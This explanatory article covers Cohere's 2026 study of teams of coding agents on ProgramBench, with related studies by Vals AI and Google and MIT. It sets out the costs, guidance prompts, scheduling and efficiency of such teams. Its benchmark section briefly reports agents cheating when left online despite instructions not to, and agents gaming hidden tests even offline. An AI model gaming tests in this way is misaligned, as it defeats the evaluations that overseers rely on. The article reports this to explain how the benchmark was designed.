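# Cohere's study of how to organize teams of AI coding agents

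## Why one would use a team of coding agents, and what Cohere asked

In October 2026, six researchers at Cohere, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and its research lab, Cohere Labs, published a study of how to spend money on teams of AI programmers. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) put one agent in charge of a programming task, let it pass parts of the work to other agents, and measured how the quality and price of the result changed as they altered the team. The paper is dated 12 October and appears in Cohere Labs' *Research Papers*, the company's own list of publications.

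Such teams were already available. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents that can start other agents, give each one part of a task and combine the results, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model is a program that continues text. It can write code, but it cannot by itself check whether the code runs. A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to list files, run a program or change a line of code. The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing its next command. In Cohere's study, a single agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strong model in a family from OpenAI, issued about twenty commands per task.

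Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for writing than for reading. At the prices Samway and colleagues used, Sol cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the same family, cost $0.20 and $1.20. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The instructions, the agent's earlier commands and all the output from those commands have to fit inside it.

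This matters for cost because a model retains nothing between steps, so the surrounding software has to send it the whole history each time. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends up 40,000 tokens long, but the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 420,000. At Sol's normal reading price, that costs $1.68. Providers reduce this cost by storing their computations on text the model has already processed and charging less for that text ($0.40 per million tokens for Sol), which lowers the total here to about $0.31. Even so, the late steps of a long job cost more than the early ones.

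### Three ways to spend more on an answer

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. More of it can improve an answer because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do only a little if it answers at once. If it writes out intermediate steps, later steps can build on earlier ones. If it also runs its code, it can find and fix mistakes.

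The simplest way to apply more computation to a task is to let one agent work longer. Vendors often provide a setting for this, usually called "reasoning effort", and it requires no coordination. But the agent's history grows until it strains the context window, and an agent that misread the task at the start may build on that mistake for the rest of its run. It is also slow, since each step has to wait for the one before. In *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), an essay on the Kalzumeus Software blog, the writer complains that he or she waits too long for a single agent to finish, and reports that two or three agents were about the most one person could sensibly run by hand. A hedge fund the writer consults for has a system that runs from two to more than a hundred agents together.

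A customer can also pay for several independent attempts at the same task and keep the best. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), an early system of this kind, had a model draft a change to a codebase and a script to test it, then revise both over several rounds. It repeated this process many times for each bug report or request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For an agent that succeeds one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct program.

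Someone still has to identify a correct solution among the ten attempts. A customer who picks one at random has the same one-in-five chance of success as with a single attempt, but has paid ten times as much. Further gains also become more expensive. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often grows log-linearly with the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. Choosing between attempts is harder than usual with coding agents. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, point out that the standard methods suit short answers that can be compared directly, whereas an agent's attempt is a long series of actions and partial progress.

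Another weakness of independent attempts is that an agent that discovers something useful cannot tell the others. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share notes and files in a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent ones. But independent agents could still do better when the compute budget was small or when the agents had no clear measure of their own progress.

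The remaining option, which Cohere studied, is to divide a single attempt among several agents. The agents can work at the same time, and each carries a shorter history. In the example above, two agents that take ten steps each would read 220,000 tokens in total, about half of what the single agent read. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, attributes the scaling of its very large teams less to parallel work than to splitting the context between agents that plan and agents that execute.

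How much a team can gain depends on whether the task can be divided into parts that agents can work on at the same time. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams of models with networks of computers and found that the same classical laws describe both, and that the structure of the task limits the gain. The best-known law of this type is Amdahl's. If half of a job must be done in sequence, four workers can finish it at most 1.6 times as fast as one, sixteen workers at most 1.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can do it twice as fast. Amdahl's law covers only speed, not whether a team writes a better program than a single agent or whether the improvement is worth the money.

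### A lead and its workers

In Cohere's teams, one agent, the lead, receives the whole task, hands out subtasks and produces the final program. The other agents, the workers, each receive only a subtask and report back to the lead.

Suppose the task is to rebuild a small program that converts tables from one file format to another, given only the finished program and its manual. The lead tries the program a few times and starts three workers. It asks one to find out how the program treats commas inside quotation marks, another to feed it damaged files and record the error messages, and the third to list every output format. Each worker begins with only its assignment in its history, runs its experiments and sends back a report. The lead reads the reports and writes the converter. It could instead have had each worker write the code for a single format, or written all the code itself and then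 sent the workers to look for bugs.

Any of these arrangements can waste money. Two workers who don't know about each other may both work out how the program reads its settings, and the customer pays for the same work twice. Some duplication is hard to avoid because every worker starts without what the lead has learned and has to reread some of the same material.

Workers that write code can also interfere with each other's work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), an account of Cursor's experiments, describes agents whose edits to the same files conflict, so that they overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. Cursor ran its agents at a far larger scale than Cohere did, so a team of five may not have this trouble to the same degree.

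Combining the results also takes effort. Writing and reading reports uses tokens, and the reports fill up the lead's context window and may contradict one another. Code from several workers has to fit together even if each piece works alone. An earlier Cursor team had an integrator agent that was meant to resolve conflicts between the others' work, but according to The Decoder, it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

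Teams can be expensive. Vals AI gave two models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the same programming tasks as single agents and as teams, each at two levels of reasoning effort. (GPT 6 Sol is a later model than the GPT-5.6 Sol in Cohere's study.) The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI recommends weighing a team against raising the reasoning effort of a single agent.

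### Where the next dollar should go

Samway and colleagues approach team design by starting with a single agent and asking where additional spending should go. At their prices, a dollar buys 50,000 tokens of writing from Sol or about 830,000 from Luna. Another dollar could go toward a better lead, better workers, more workers, or help at one stage of the job, such as exploring the task before anyone writes code. The best choice is not obvious in advance. Nearly seventeen times as much text from a weaker model may contain more useful findings or more mistakes for the lead to clean up.

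To find out, the researchers built their own harness (the software that gives the models tools, starts workers and carries results between agents) and ran it mainly on ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks much like the file converter above. They varied the stage at which the lead delegates, the models in the team, and the number of workers, one at a time. This makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the results, but it leaves many combinations untested, so the best team in the study may not be the best possible.

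Cohere's researchers recorded a reward and a cost for each team. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 based on hidden tests of the finished program, and the cost is the price in dollars of all the tokens the agents read and wrote. They then looked for the teams on the reward-cost Pareto frontier. A team is on the frontier if no other team in the comparison does at least as well on both measures and better on one of them. For example, suppose team A costs $1 and scores 0.50, team B costs $2 and scores 0.60, and team C costs $3 and scores 0.58. C is not on the frontier, because B costs less and scores higher. A and B are both on it, and the choice between them depends on whether an extra 0.10 of reward is worth an extra dollar to the customer.

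People compare single models in the same way. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a coding benchmark from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, plots each model's score against its average cost per attempt. Among the models that score highest for their cost, Claude Opus 5.5 is at the expensive end and smaller models such as Luna and Haiku are at the cheap end.

A frontier of this kind covers only the teams that have been tried, at the prices of the time, so a price cut or a new model can change it. When two teams have nearly the same reward, which one appears to be on the frontier may be due to chance. The frontier also compares only reward and cost, not time, so a customer in a hurry may reasonably pay for a faster team that isn't on it.

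Cohere has a commercial interest in the subject. On 5 October, a week before the paper's date, it launched a new version of its platform for running AI agents inside large organizations. According to the launch post, *North 2*, the platform has a redesigned system for coordinating agents and works with models from other companies. Riley (2026), in *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration*, adds that administrators can track token use by individual agent and cap spending across the company. Cohere stands to gain if customers believe that good coordination can replace some of their spending on expensive models.

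The study does not promote a Cohere model. All eight models in the paper's table come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cohere makes a 30-billion-parameter coding model for this kind of work, introduced in Cohere's *North Mini Code*, but the researchers did not include it. Their results therefore give no direct evidence of how a Cohere model would perform as a lead or as a worker.

Samway and colleagues report three main findings. Workers are most valuable in planning, which here includes exploring how the original program behaves. Cheap models are worth their price as planners under a strong lead, but they lower the reward when they write the code. Adding planners keeps improving the result, while additional implementers and verifiers stop helping beyond four. The researchers' best-known example combines all three findings: a Sol lead with sixteen Luna planners came within 0.014 of the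 reward of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost.

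## How the experiments were built and scored

Samway and colleagues built a small harness so that they could change one feature of a team while keeping the rest the same. They modelled it on mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal coding agent that several benchmarks use as a baseline. Every agent gets a command line, and the lead also gets a tool called `delegate_agent` for handing out work.

### One run from start to finish

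In the file converter example, the harness sends the full task to the lead as its first message. To find out what happens with damaged files, the lead calls `delegate_agent` with an assignment in ordinary English. The harness then starts a worker with a short standing prompt and sends it the assignment as its first message.

The worker sees only that assignment, so if the lead forgets to mention that error messages must match the original exactly, the worker may well paraphrase them loosely. The lead also lacks the worker's context, and the researchers' standing prompt warns workers: "Do not assume that the lead shares your context."

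The worker runs its own commands until it decides it has finished. The harness then sends the worker's last message to the lead as a report. If the worker tried thirty damaged files and described them in three sentences, the lead sees only those three sentences. This keeps the lead's history short, but the lead has to ask again to learn anything the report left out.

The lead can ask the same worker again because every worker has an ID, such as `agent_1`. When the lead includes that ID in a new call, the harness resumes the worker with its earlier conversation intact and adds the new assignment at the end. Without an ID, the lead gets a new worker. A resumed worker already has information about the damaged files in its history, but that longer history makes each step more expensive.

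The whole team works in one sandbox, an isolated computing environment with a single set of files. Workers can therefore leave code where the lead will find it instead of copying it into a report. They can also interfere with each other's work, and the lead is responsible for giving them assignments that don't conflict. A worker that builds its own version of the original program in the required place overwrites the original, although the sandbox has a spare copy elsewhere.

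By default, the harness lets a lead start at most five different workers. Resuming an old worker doesn't count towards the cap. Many leads used all five places, so the cap might have held the teams back. The researchers tested this by raising it to twenty in ten settings, with one run each. Reward changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction, and eight of the ten changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cost rose by 5% to 17% in seven settings. Under full-workflow guidance, leads mostly used the higher cap to start new workers instead of resuming old ones. The cap of five therefore seems to have done little harm to teams whose lead chooses the team size.

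### Blocking and asynchronous leads

After delegating, a blocking lead does nothing until its workers have finished. The workers can still run in parallel if the lead starts them in the same turn. If three workers need two, three and five minutes, the lead waits five minutes when it starts them together and ten when it starts them one after another.

An asynchronous lead gets the worker's ID back immediately and keeps working. When a worker finishes, the harness attaches its report to the output of whatever command the lead runs next. The lead can also check which workers are still running, or pause until the next report arrives.

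Blocking lets the lead decide with complete results. An asynchronous lead can save time, but it has to judge when it knows enough to start writing, and a report on error messages may arrive while it is debugging something else. Under either schedule, the lead and a running worker cannot talk to each other, except in a separate experiment where the researchers added a messaging tool.

### What the researchers told the lead

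Under minimal guidance, a single agent receives the task and no advice. A lead receives a description of its tools and an instruction to give workers "distinct, independent tasks that will not conflict with one another". The lead can delegate early, late or not at all.

Full-workflow guidance is much longer. It divides the job into planning, implementation and verification, with the instruction "Use sub-agents during all three phases." During planning, the lead should send workers to investigate different aspects of the program and forbid them to edit the implementation. It should collect every report and resolve contradictions before settling on a plan. During implementation, it should assign each worker particular files and handle the connections between them itself. Once the program works, it should send workers to find faults, preferably in parts they did not write. Workers should give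 exact steps for reproducing each fault and leave the repair to the lead or a later assignment.

The single agent gets a version of this prompt with the same three phases but no workers. Otherwise, a team's apparent advantage could come mostly from the prompt's advice rather than the extra agents.

The other three prompts confine workers to one stage. With planning-only guidance, the lead uses workers to explore, then has to "stop delegating" and write and check the whole program itself. With implementation-only guidance, the lead plans alone, assigns pieces of the code to workers, combines their work and does the final checks. With verification-only guidance, the lead brings in workers once it has a complete program that passes basic checks.

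The harness does not enforce these instructions, so a lead told to save its workers for verification can still call them earlier. The prompts also differ in more than the stage they name. The planning-only prompt has detailed advice on dividing up an investigation and a short paragraph on everything after it, while the verification-only prompt goes into detail about testing and covers planning in a few words. Some of the difference between two teams may therefore come from what the lead learned from its prompt rather than from what its workers did.

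### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Nearly all of Cohere's evidence comes from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard. The researchers took 200 open-source programs, compiled them and removed the source code. The programs range from small command-line utilities to ones as large as FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, or the PHP language interpreter. The median original has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

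The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation and any images or similar files that it could not easily make. It has to deliver source code and a script that turns it into a working program. It can choose any programming language and internal design, since only the program's behavior counts.

The agent may not look up the source code, submit the original program inside a thin wrapper, or take the original apart with tools that reveal its inner workings. It also has no internet access, because instructions alone did not seem to prevent cheating. When Yang and colleagues left the connection on and only told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger of the four models they tried. The judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so catching cheats afterwards was not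 a reliable alternative. According to Snorkel AI (2026), which runs another coding benchmark, the ProgramBench team has since described agents gaming the tests even without internet access.

An agent could also remember a public program from its training. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making models write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did worse, but all three GPT models did slightly better. Cohere's single GPT-5.6 agents wrote Python in 86% to 92% of tasks, although most of the originals are in Rust, Go, C or C++. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to explain much of these agents' scores, though they may well remember how a famous program behaves.

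### How hidden tests produce a score

Yang and colleagues had another AI agent write the tests. This agent could see the original source code, and it ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the outputs. A test for the file converter might supply a table with a comma inside quotation marks and check that the new program prints exactly what the old one printed. The researchers discarded tests that the original did not pass reliably and tests that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The agent rebuilding the program never sees them.

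Because the test writer had the source code, it could have tested behavior that nobody could discover without it. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option. The tests were also fairly thorough, running 79.7% of the lines of code on average in a sample of 100 programs, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On twelve projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program, the generated tests covered slightly less code than the developers' tests, 62% against 66%.

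Yang and colleagues mainly report the share of programs that an agent fully rebuilds, meaning that the new version passes every test. Samway and colleagues instead average the reward, which gives credit for passing some of the tests, over the 200 tasks. Suppose one agent passes 60% of the tests on each of ten programs, and another fully rebuilds six of them but fails every test on the other four. Both have a mean reward of 0.60, but the first has a success rate of 0% and the second has a success rate of 60%.

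A mean reward of 0.60 also does not mean that 60% of each program works, because many tests may depend on the same feature and a single failure can reveal a basic flaw. Yang and colleagues consider the fraction of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models with each other. Cohere uses it this way, but a customer who needs a complete replacement for an old program would learn more from the stricter measure. Vetto, which has an interest in promoting its 50-task variant, *ProgramBench Vetted*, names duplicated tests and unfair tasks among the problems it set out to fix. Neither measure covers the new program's speed or how easily a person could maintain its code.

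In the original evaluation, in May 2026, none of nine models met the strict measure of fully rebuilding a program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026), one of its lead authors, announced the first solved task. GPT-5.5 had solved it at two levels of reasoning effort, once in C and once in Python. A database from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores still have room to rise. Among the configurations Cohere ran three times, the highest mean reward was 0.636, from an asynchronous all-Sol team with planning-only guidance.

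The benchmark's design matters for Cohere's findings. Much of the work is discovering what the original program does, and the four agents that Yang and colleagues examined most closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions running or inspecting it. Helpers who explore therefore have plenty to do, but they would have less to do on a job that comes with a full specification. This is one reason Cohere's researchers also tried a second benchmark, Commit0-Lite.

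### Models, prices and effort

The main experiments use three models from the GPT-5.6 family. Samway and colleagues calculated every cost from the following prices, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input (text read) | Output (text written) | Stored input, read again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| Terra | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 |
| Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |

A single agent with full-workflow guidance cost an average of $0.38 per task with Sol, $0.16 with Terra and about one cent with Luna. These figures cover only the models' tokens, not the computers that run the agents' commands.

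All three models ran at medium reasoning effort. The guided Sol agent stopped on its own after about 22 commands and two and a half minutes, a short time for a job that Yang and colleagues guess would take people days or even months. A customer might get more out of it by raising the effort setting, an option Vals AI recommends weighing against a team. Samway and colleagues ran Sol only at medium effort, so their results can't show whether higher effort or a team is better value for money.

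### Points per $100

Teams nearly always cost more than single agents, so the researchers needed a way to compare what the extra money bought. They define efficiency as

efficiency = (*R*_team − *R*_solo) / (*C*_team − *C*_solo)

where *R* is the mean reward and *C* is the inference cost of the whole benchmark. They express the result in points per $100.

The all-Sol blocking team with planning-only guidance scored 0.634 at $1.12 per task, while the single Sol agent with full-workflow guidance scored 0.577 at $0.38. The team scored 0.057 (5.7 points) higher and cost $0.74 more per task, or $148 more over 200 tasks. This is a gain of about 3.8 points per additional $100.

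The team's measured gain depends heavily on which single agent it is compared with. With minimal guidance, the single Sol agent scored 0.521 at $0.24 per task. Compared with that agent, the same team would have gained 11.3 points for $176, or 6.4 points per $100. But some of that gain would come from the longer prompt, so the guided agent is the fairer comparison.

Efficiency also depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark, because the reward is an average and the cost is a total. If ProgramBench had only 100 similar tasks, the same team would achieve the same gain at half the extra cost, doubling its efficiency. For a customer with one program to rebuild, a cost of about 13 cents per point is easier to interpret.

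A team can have high efficiency with only a small improvement. A team that gains one point for an extra $2 has an efficiency of 50, over thirteen times that of the all-Sol planning team, but less than a fifth of its gain. If a team costs no more than the single agent, the formula isn't useful because the denominator is zero or negative. When such a team also scores higher, Samway and colleagues record that it beats the single agent on both cost and score.

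The efficiency formula gives the average return on all the money spent beyond the cost of a single agent, although the researchers describe it as a way to ask where the next dollar should go. The first dollars added may have produced most of the gain and the last ones very little, so a team with a good average is not necessarily worth enlarging.

### Changing one thing at a time

Samway and colleagues first state the problem in its ideal form. A team *c* is a combination of four choices: the stage at which the lead delegates, the worker model, the number of workers and the lead model. For a budget *B*, the best team is the one that solves

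maximize *R*(*c*) subject to *C*(*c*) ≤ *B*.

Solving this for every possible budget would give the full reward-cost frontier, but the only way to find out how well a team does is to run it on the benchmark. Four kinds of stage guidance, three leads, three worker models, four team sizes and two schedules already make 288 combinations. The researchers ran 56 GPT-5.6 configurations, including the single agents, three times each. That took 33,600 task attempts and, going by the reported costs, roughly $16,000 in tokens.

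They therefore varied the stage first, then the models and finally the number of workers, each time building on the most efficient choice so far. This kind of search can miss a good team if the effect of one choice depends on another, for instance if strong verifiers only become worthwhile in a large group.

The researchers partly guarded against this by comparing the stages again with cheap workers and at several team sizes. But every team with a fixed number of workers used Luna for those workers, so there is no result for sixteen Sol planners. All the workers in a team use the same model, so no team had cheap planners and strong verifiers. Samway and colleagues therefore call their best teams "empirical operating points rather than guaranteed optima".

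### How much the scores vary

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a team's work on the same task varies from run to run. On a single task, the rewards from two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.057 to 0.113 on average, depending on the configuration. A customer who compares two teams on one program may therefore choose the one that did better by chance.

Good and bad luck largely cancel over 200 tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the next, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √200, or about 14. For the guided Sol agent, a typical difference of 0.066 on one task becomes about 0.005 on the whole benchmark, close to the reported standard deviation of 0.006 in its mean reward across three runs. The largest standard deviation for any GPT-5.6 configuration was 0.014, for an all-Luna team, and no configuration with a Sol lead exceeded 0.009.

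The mean reward depends on which 200 programs were chosen, and more runs do not remove that uncertainty. The 95% intervals that account for it extend about 0.03 either way. For the all-Sol planning team in the example above, the interval runs from 0.601 to 0.667, and for the guided single agent from 0.546 to 0.608. These intervals overlap slightly, but both setups worked on the same programs, and a program that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The researchers therefore subtract one reward from the other on each task and calculate the interval for the differences, which is a more sensitive test.

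The experiments with a fixed number of workers had only one run each, so a one-point gap between two of those teams is less reliable than the same gap between averages of three runs.

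## First experiment: a single agent against a team of equals

Samway and colleagues first compared a single Sol agent with an all-Sol team on the 200 ProgramBench tasks. In the team, a Sol lead could start up to five Sol workers. They tested both the single agent and the team with minimal guidance and with full-workflow guidance, and they tested the team with a blocking lead and with an asynchronous one. The table shows the average of three runs for each setup. A tool call is one use of a tool by any agent, usually to run a command.

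| Setup | Guidance | Reward | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | minimal | 0.521 | $0.24 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Single agent | full-workflow | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 | 22 |
| Asynchronous team | minimal | 0.559 | $0.91 | 2.6 | 84 |
| Blocking team | minimal | 0.618 | $1.28 | 6.5 | 96 |
| Asynchronous team | full-workflow | 0.632 | $2.55 | 7.6 | 140 |
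| Blocking team | full-workflow | 0.631 | $2.29 | 9.5 | 118 |

Every team scored higher than the single agent with the same guidance, and cost between 3.8 and 6.7 times as much.

The teams were also slower than the single agent, even though their workers ran in parallel. The single agent made about twenty tool calls, while the teams made four to six times as many in total. Each call cost about the same, at 1.7 cents for the guided single agent and 1.8 to 1.9 cents for the guided teams. Shorter histories may have saved some money on each worker, but the extra calls cost more than any such saving.

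### What better instructions are worth

The cheapest improvement in the table came from giving the single agent full-workflow guidance, which raised its reward by 5.6 points and its cost by $0.14 per task. Adding workers to that guided agent raised the reward by another 5.4 or 5.5 points, but cost roughly $2 more per task. In the study's unit, the guidance gained 20 points per $100 and the blocking team gained 1.4.

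The prompt alone accounts for half of the 11-point gap between the single agent with minimal guidance and the full-workflow teams. The guided single agent beat the asynchronous team with minimal guidance and cost less than half as much.

The longer prompt requires the agent to investigate edge cases and failures before it writes much code, to cover the program's behavior broadly before polishing details, and to attack its own work at the end. The agent made only three more tool calls as a result, but each cost more, so the agent probably wrote more between calls. The experiment can't show which of these instructions helped.

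The benefits of guidance and workers also seem to overlap. With minimal guidance, the blocking team scored 9.7 points higher than the single agent, but with full-workflow guidance the gap was only 5.4. Full-workflow guidance added 5.6 points for a single agent and 1.3 for a blocking team. Those 1.3 points cost an extra dollar per task, the worst value for money in the table. A likely reason for the overlap is that a lead with workers to keep busy has them explore and test even without instructions to do so, whereas a single agent needs the reminder.

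The gains did not split evenly between guidance and team for every model. Luna gained 2.7 points from the guidance and about 3 more from the team, while Terra gained 1.9 points from the guidance and then 6.5 to 7.4 from the team. Terra is the best case for teams in this experiment, but the all-Terra team with full-workflow guidance still reached at most 0.545, at about a dollar per task, while a single guided Sol agent scored 0.577 for $0.38. A customer with a Terra agent and some money to spare would do better to upgrade the model before adding a team.

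### Leads that did not wait

With minimal guidance, the asynchronous all-Sol team took 2.6 minutes per task, compared with 6.5 for the blocking team, but scored 5.9 points lower. Samway and colleagues read some of the logs and found that the asynchronous lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished.

In the file converter example, the lead might start three workers, write the converter from its own notes and submit it while one worker is still listing the output formats. The customer has paid for that worker's tokens, but the converter uses nothing the worker learned.

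A blocking lead can't make this mistake. The asynchronous lead's minimal prompt even encourages it to "continue planning, using tools, and making progress" while its workers run. The asynchronous lead also resumed an earlier worker in 3% of its delegations, compared with 15% for the blocking lead.

With full-workflow guidance, which tells the lead to collect every report before moving on, the asynchronous and blocking teams scored within 0.001 of each other. But the asynchronous team now took 7.6 minutes, losing most of its speed advantage. It was still 20% faster than the blocking team and cost 11% more.

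The researchers credit the instruction to collect reports, which is plausible but hard to confirm because the same prompt also roughly doubled the number of delegations and added a verification stage. A small extra run, with only that sentence added to the minimal prompt, would have tested the explanation. The other models did not show the same gap. With minimal guidance, all-Terra teams scored 0.484 asynchronously and 0.486 with blocking, and all-Luna teams scored 0.390 and 0.391. Their blocking teams had gained only 3 to 4 points from their workers, so a lead that didn't wait for them had less to lose.

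### Larger gains on easy programs

Samway and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty. The gains from teams were generally largest on the easy tasks and shrank as the tasks got harder. (The exception was teams that delegated only implementation.)

This doesn't fit the usual argument for teams, which is that a big job overwhelms a single agent's context window. If that were the main reason teams help, they should help most with a large program like the PHP interpreter and least with a small utility, where a single agent has less room to improve. One possible explanation is that five workers can find most of what a small program does, and the lead can then write all of it. In a very large program, the same five reports cover only a small part of the behavior, and the lead still has to write the whole program in a few minutes. The researchers did not test this explanation, and teams with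 more time or more workers might show a different pattern.

### What else the money could have bought

The experiment shows that a team with six times the budget beats a single agent. This is a weak test of teamwork, because almost any sensible use of the extra money ought to help. The researchers say they did not match budgets between setups. They report no results for spending a team's budget on one Sol agent at higher reasoning effort or on several independent Sol attempts.

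A rough calculation from the study's noise figures suggests that taking the best of several independent attempts by a single agent could rival a team. Six attempts by the guided single agent cost $2.28, almost exactly the price of the blocking full-workflow team. Two of that agent's runs on the same task differ in reward by 0.066 on average. If the rewards on each task follow a bell curve, the average gap between two runs is 1.13 standard deviations, and the best of six runs is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Always picking the best attempt would then add 0.066 × 1.27 / 1.13, or about 0.074, for a mean reward of 0.651, compared with the team's 0.631.

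The bell curve is a guess, and the answer depends on it. If most of the variation comes from an occasional bad run, the best of six would add only about half of 0.066 and reach roughly 0.61, which is below the team's score. Nobody can pick the best attempt every time without the hidden tests, but this task makes the choice easier than most because the customer can run the original program alongside all six candidates and see which matches it most often.

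So the missing comparison could go either way. The researchers could have started on it without using any more tokens, because they had already run each single agent three times on every task. They could have reported the mean reward for the best of the three runs on each task.

### Vals AI's test with two levels of effort

Vals AI has some evidence on the other alternative, a single agent that thinks harder. It published its test on 9 October 2026, three days before the date on Cohere's paper. It used its own Vibe Code Bench, in which agents build complete web applications from a written product specification. Other agents then test each finished application by clicking through it in a browser, and the score is the share of tests that pass.

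Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 applications, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum effort. As in Cohere's teams, all the agents in a team used the same model and a lead could have up to five workers, but Vals AI's limit applied to workers running at the same time. Vals AI ran each of the eight setups once. In the table, the arrows point from the single agent to the team.

| Model and effort | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) | Mean cost per app | Median minutes |
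|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

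Only the gain for Sol at medium effort is statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remains so after correcting for the four comparisons. The other three results don't rule out a benefit from teams. The interval for Opus at maximum effort, for example, includes a gain of 8 points, but the team would cost the customer about $98 more per application.

Sol provides the direct comparison that Cohere's study lacks. Starting from the single agent at medium effort, switching to a team added 7.3 points for $1.85, or 25 cents a point. Raising the single agent to maximum effort instead added 11.4 points for $3.60, or 32 cents a point, and tripled the running time. Neither is clearly the better buy, because the team is cheaper and much faster but maximum effort adds more points. Combining them is poor value. At maximum effort, a team cost $3.72 more than the single agent and scored 1.4 points higher,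 a statistically insignificant difference.

For a customer who can choose between the models, a single Opus agent at medium effort is the better option. It scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol at maximum effort scored lower and cost more, both alone and in a team. This comparison calls for some caution because Vals AI ran the two models in different harnesses, a limitation it acknowledges, according to KIberblick's *Agenten-Teams* (2026), an overview on a German AI news site.

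Sol's lead divided the application among parallel workers within the first few minutes and tested the result itself, while Opus's lead usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Opus's approach helps explain why its teams were slower than its single agents. Most of the teams' extra cost came from rereading stored text. At maximum effort, Opus's workers reread a median of 224 million stored tokens per application and the lead another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

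Unlike Cohere's test, the Vals AI test gave its teams guidance that its single agents lacked. The leads received a short instruction to split up the work, delegate it, then integrate and verify the result, but the single agents had no equivalent. Given how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from better instructions in Cohere's study, the reminder to verify may account for some of the team's 7.3 points. The tasks also differ. Vals AI's agents build from a specification, so their workers mostly write code, whereas much of the work on ProgramBench is finding out what the program does.

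### Teams on a fixed budget

A much broader study by researchers at Google and MIT did give single agents and teams the same computing budget. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately and pool their results, agents under a lead, agents that talk to one another, and a mixture of the last two. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, with the same prompts and tools for single agents and teams. The six benchmarks cover web browsing, finance, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks.

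*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports its largest relative improvement, 80.8%, for teams with a lead agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On game planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the fixed budget. The agents in a team share the tokens that one agent would have had and spend some of them on messages, so each has less left for its own part of the job.

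The single agent's own performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. In their preprint, Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tended to lower the score when the single agent's accuracy was above about 45%. On two benchmarks of programming and command-line work, this threshold correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of validation cases. They call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

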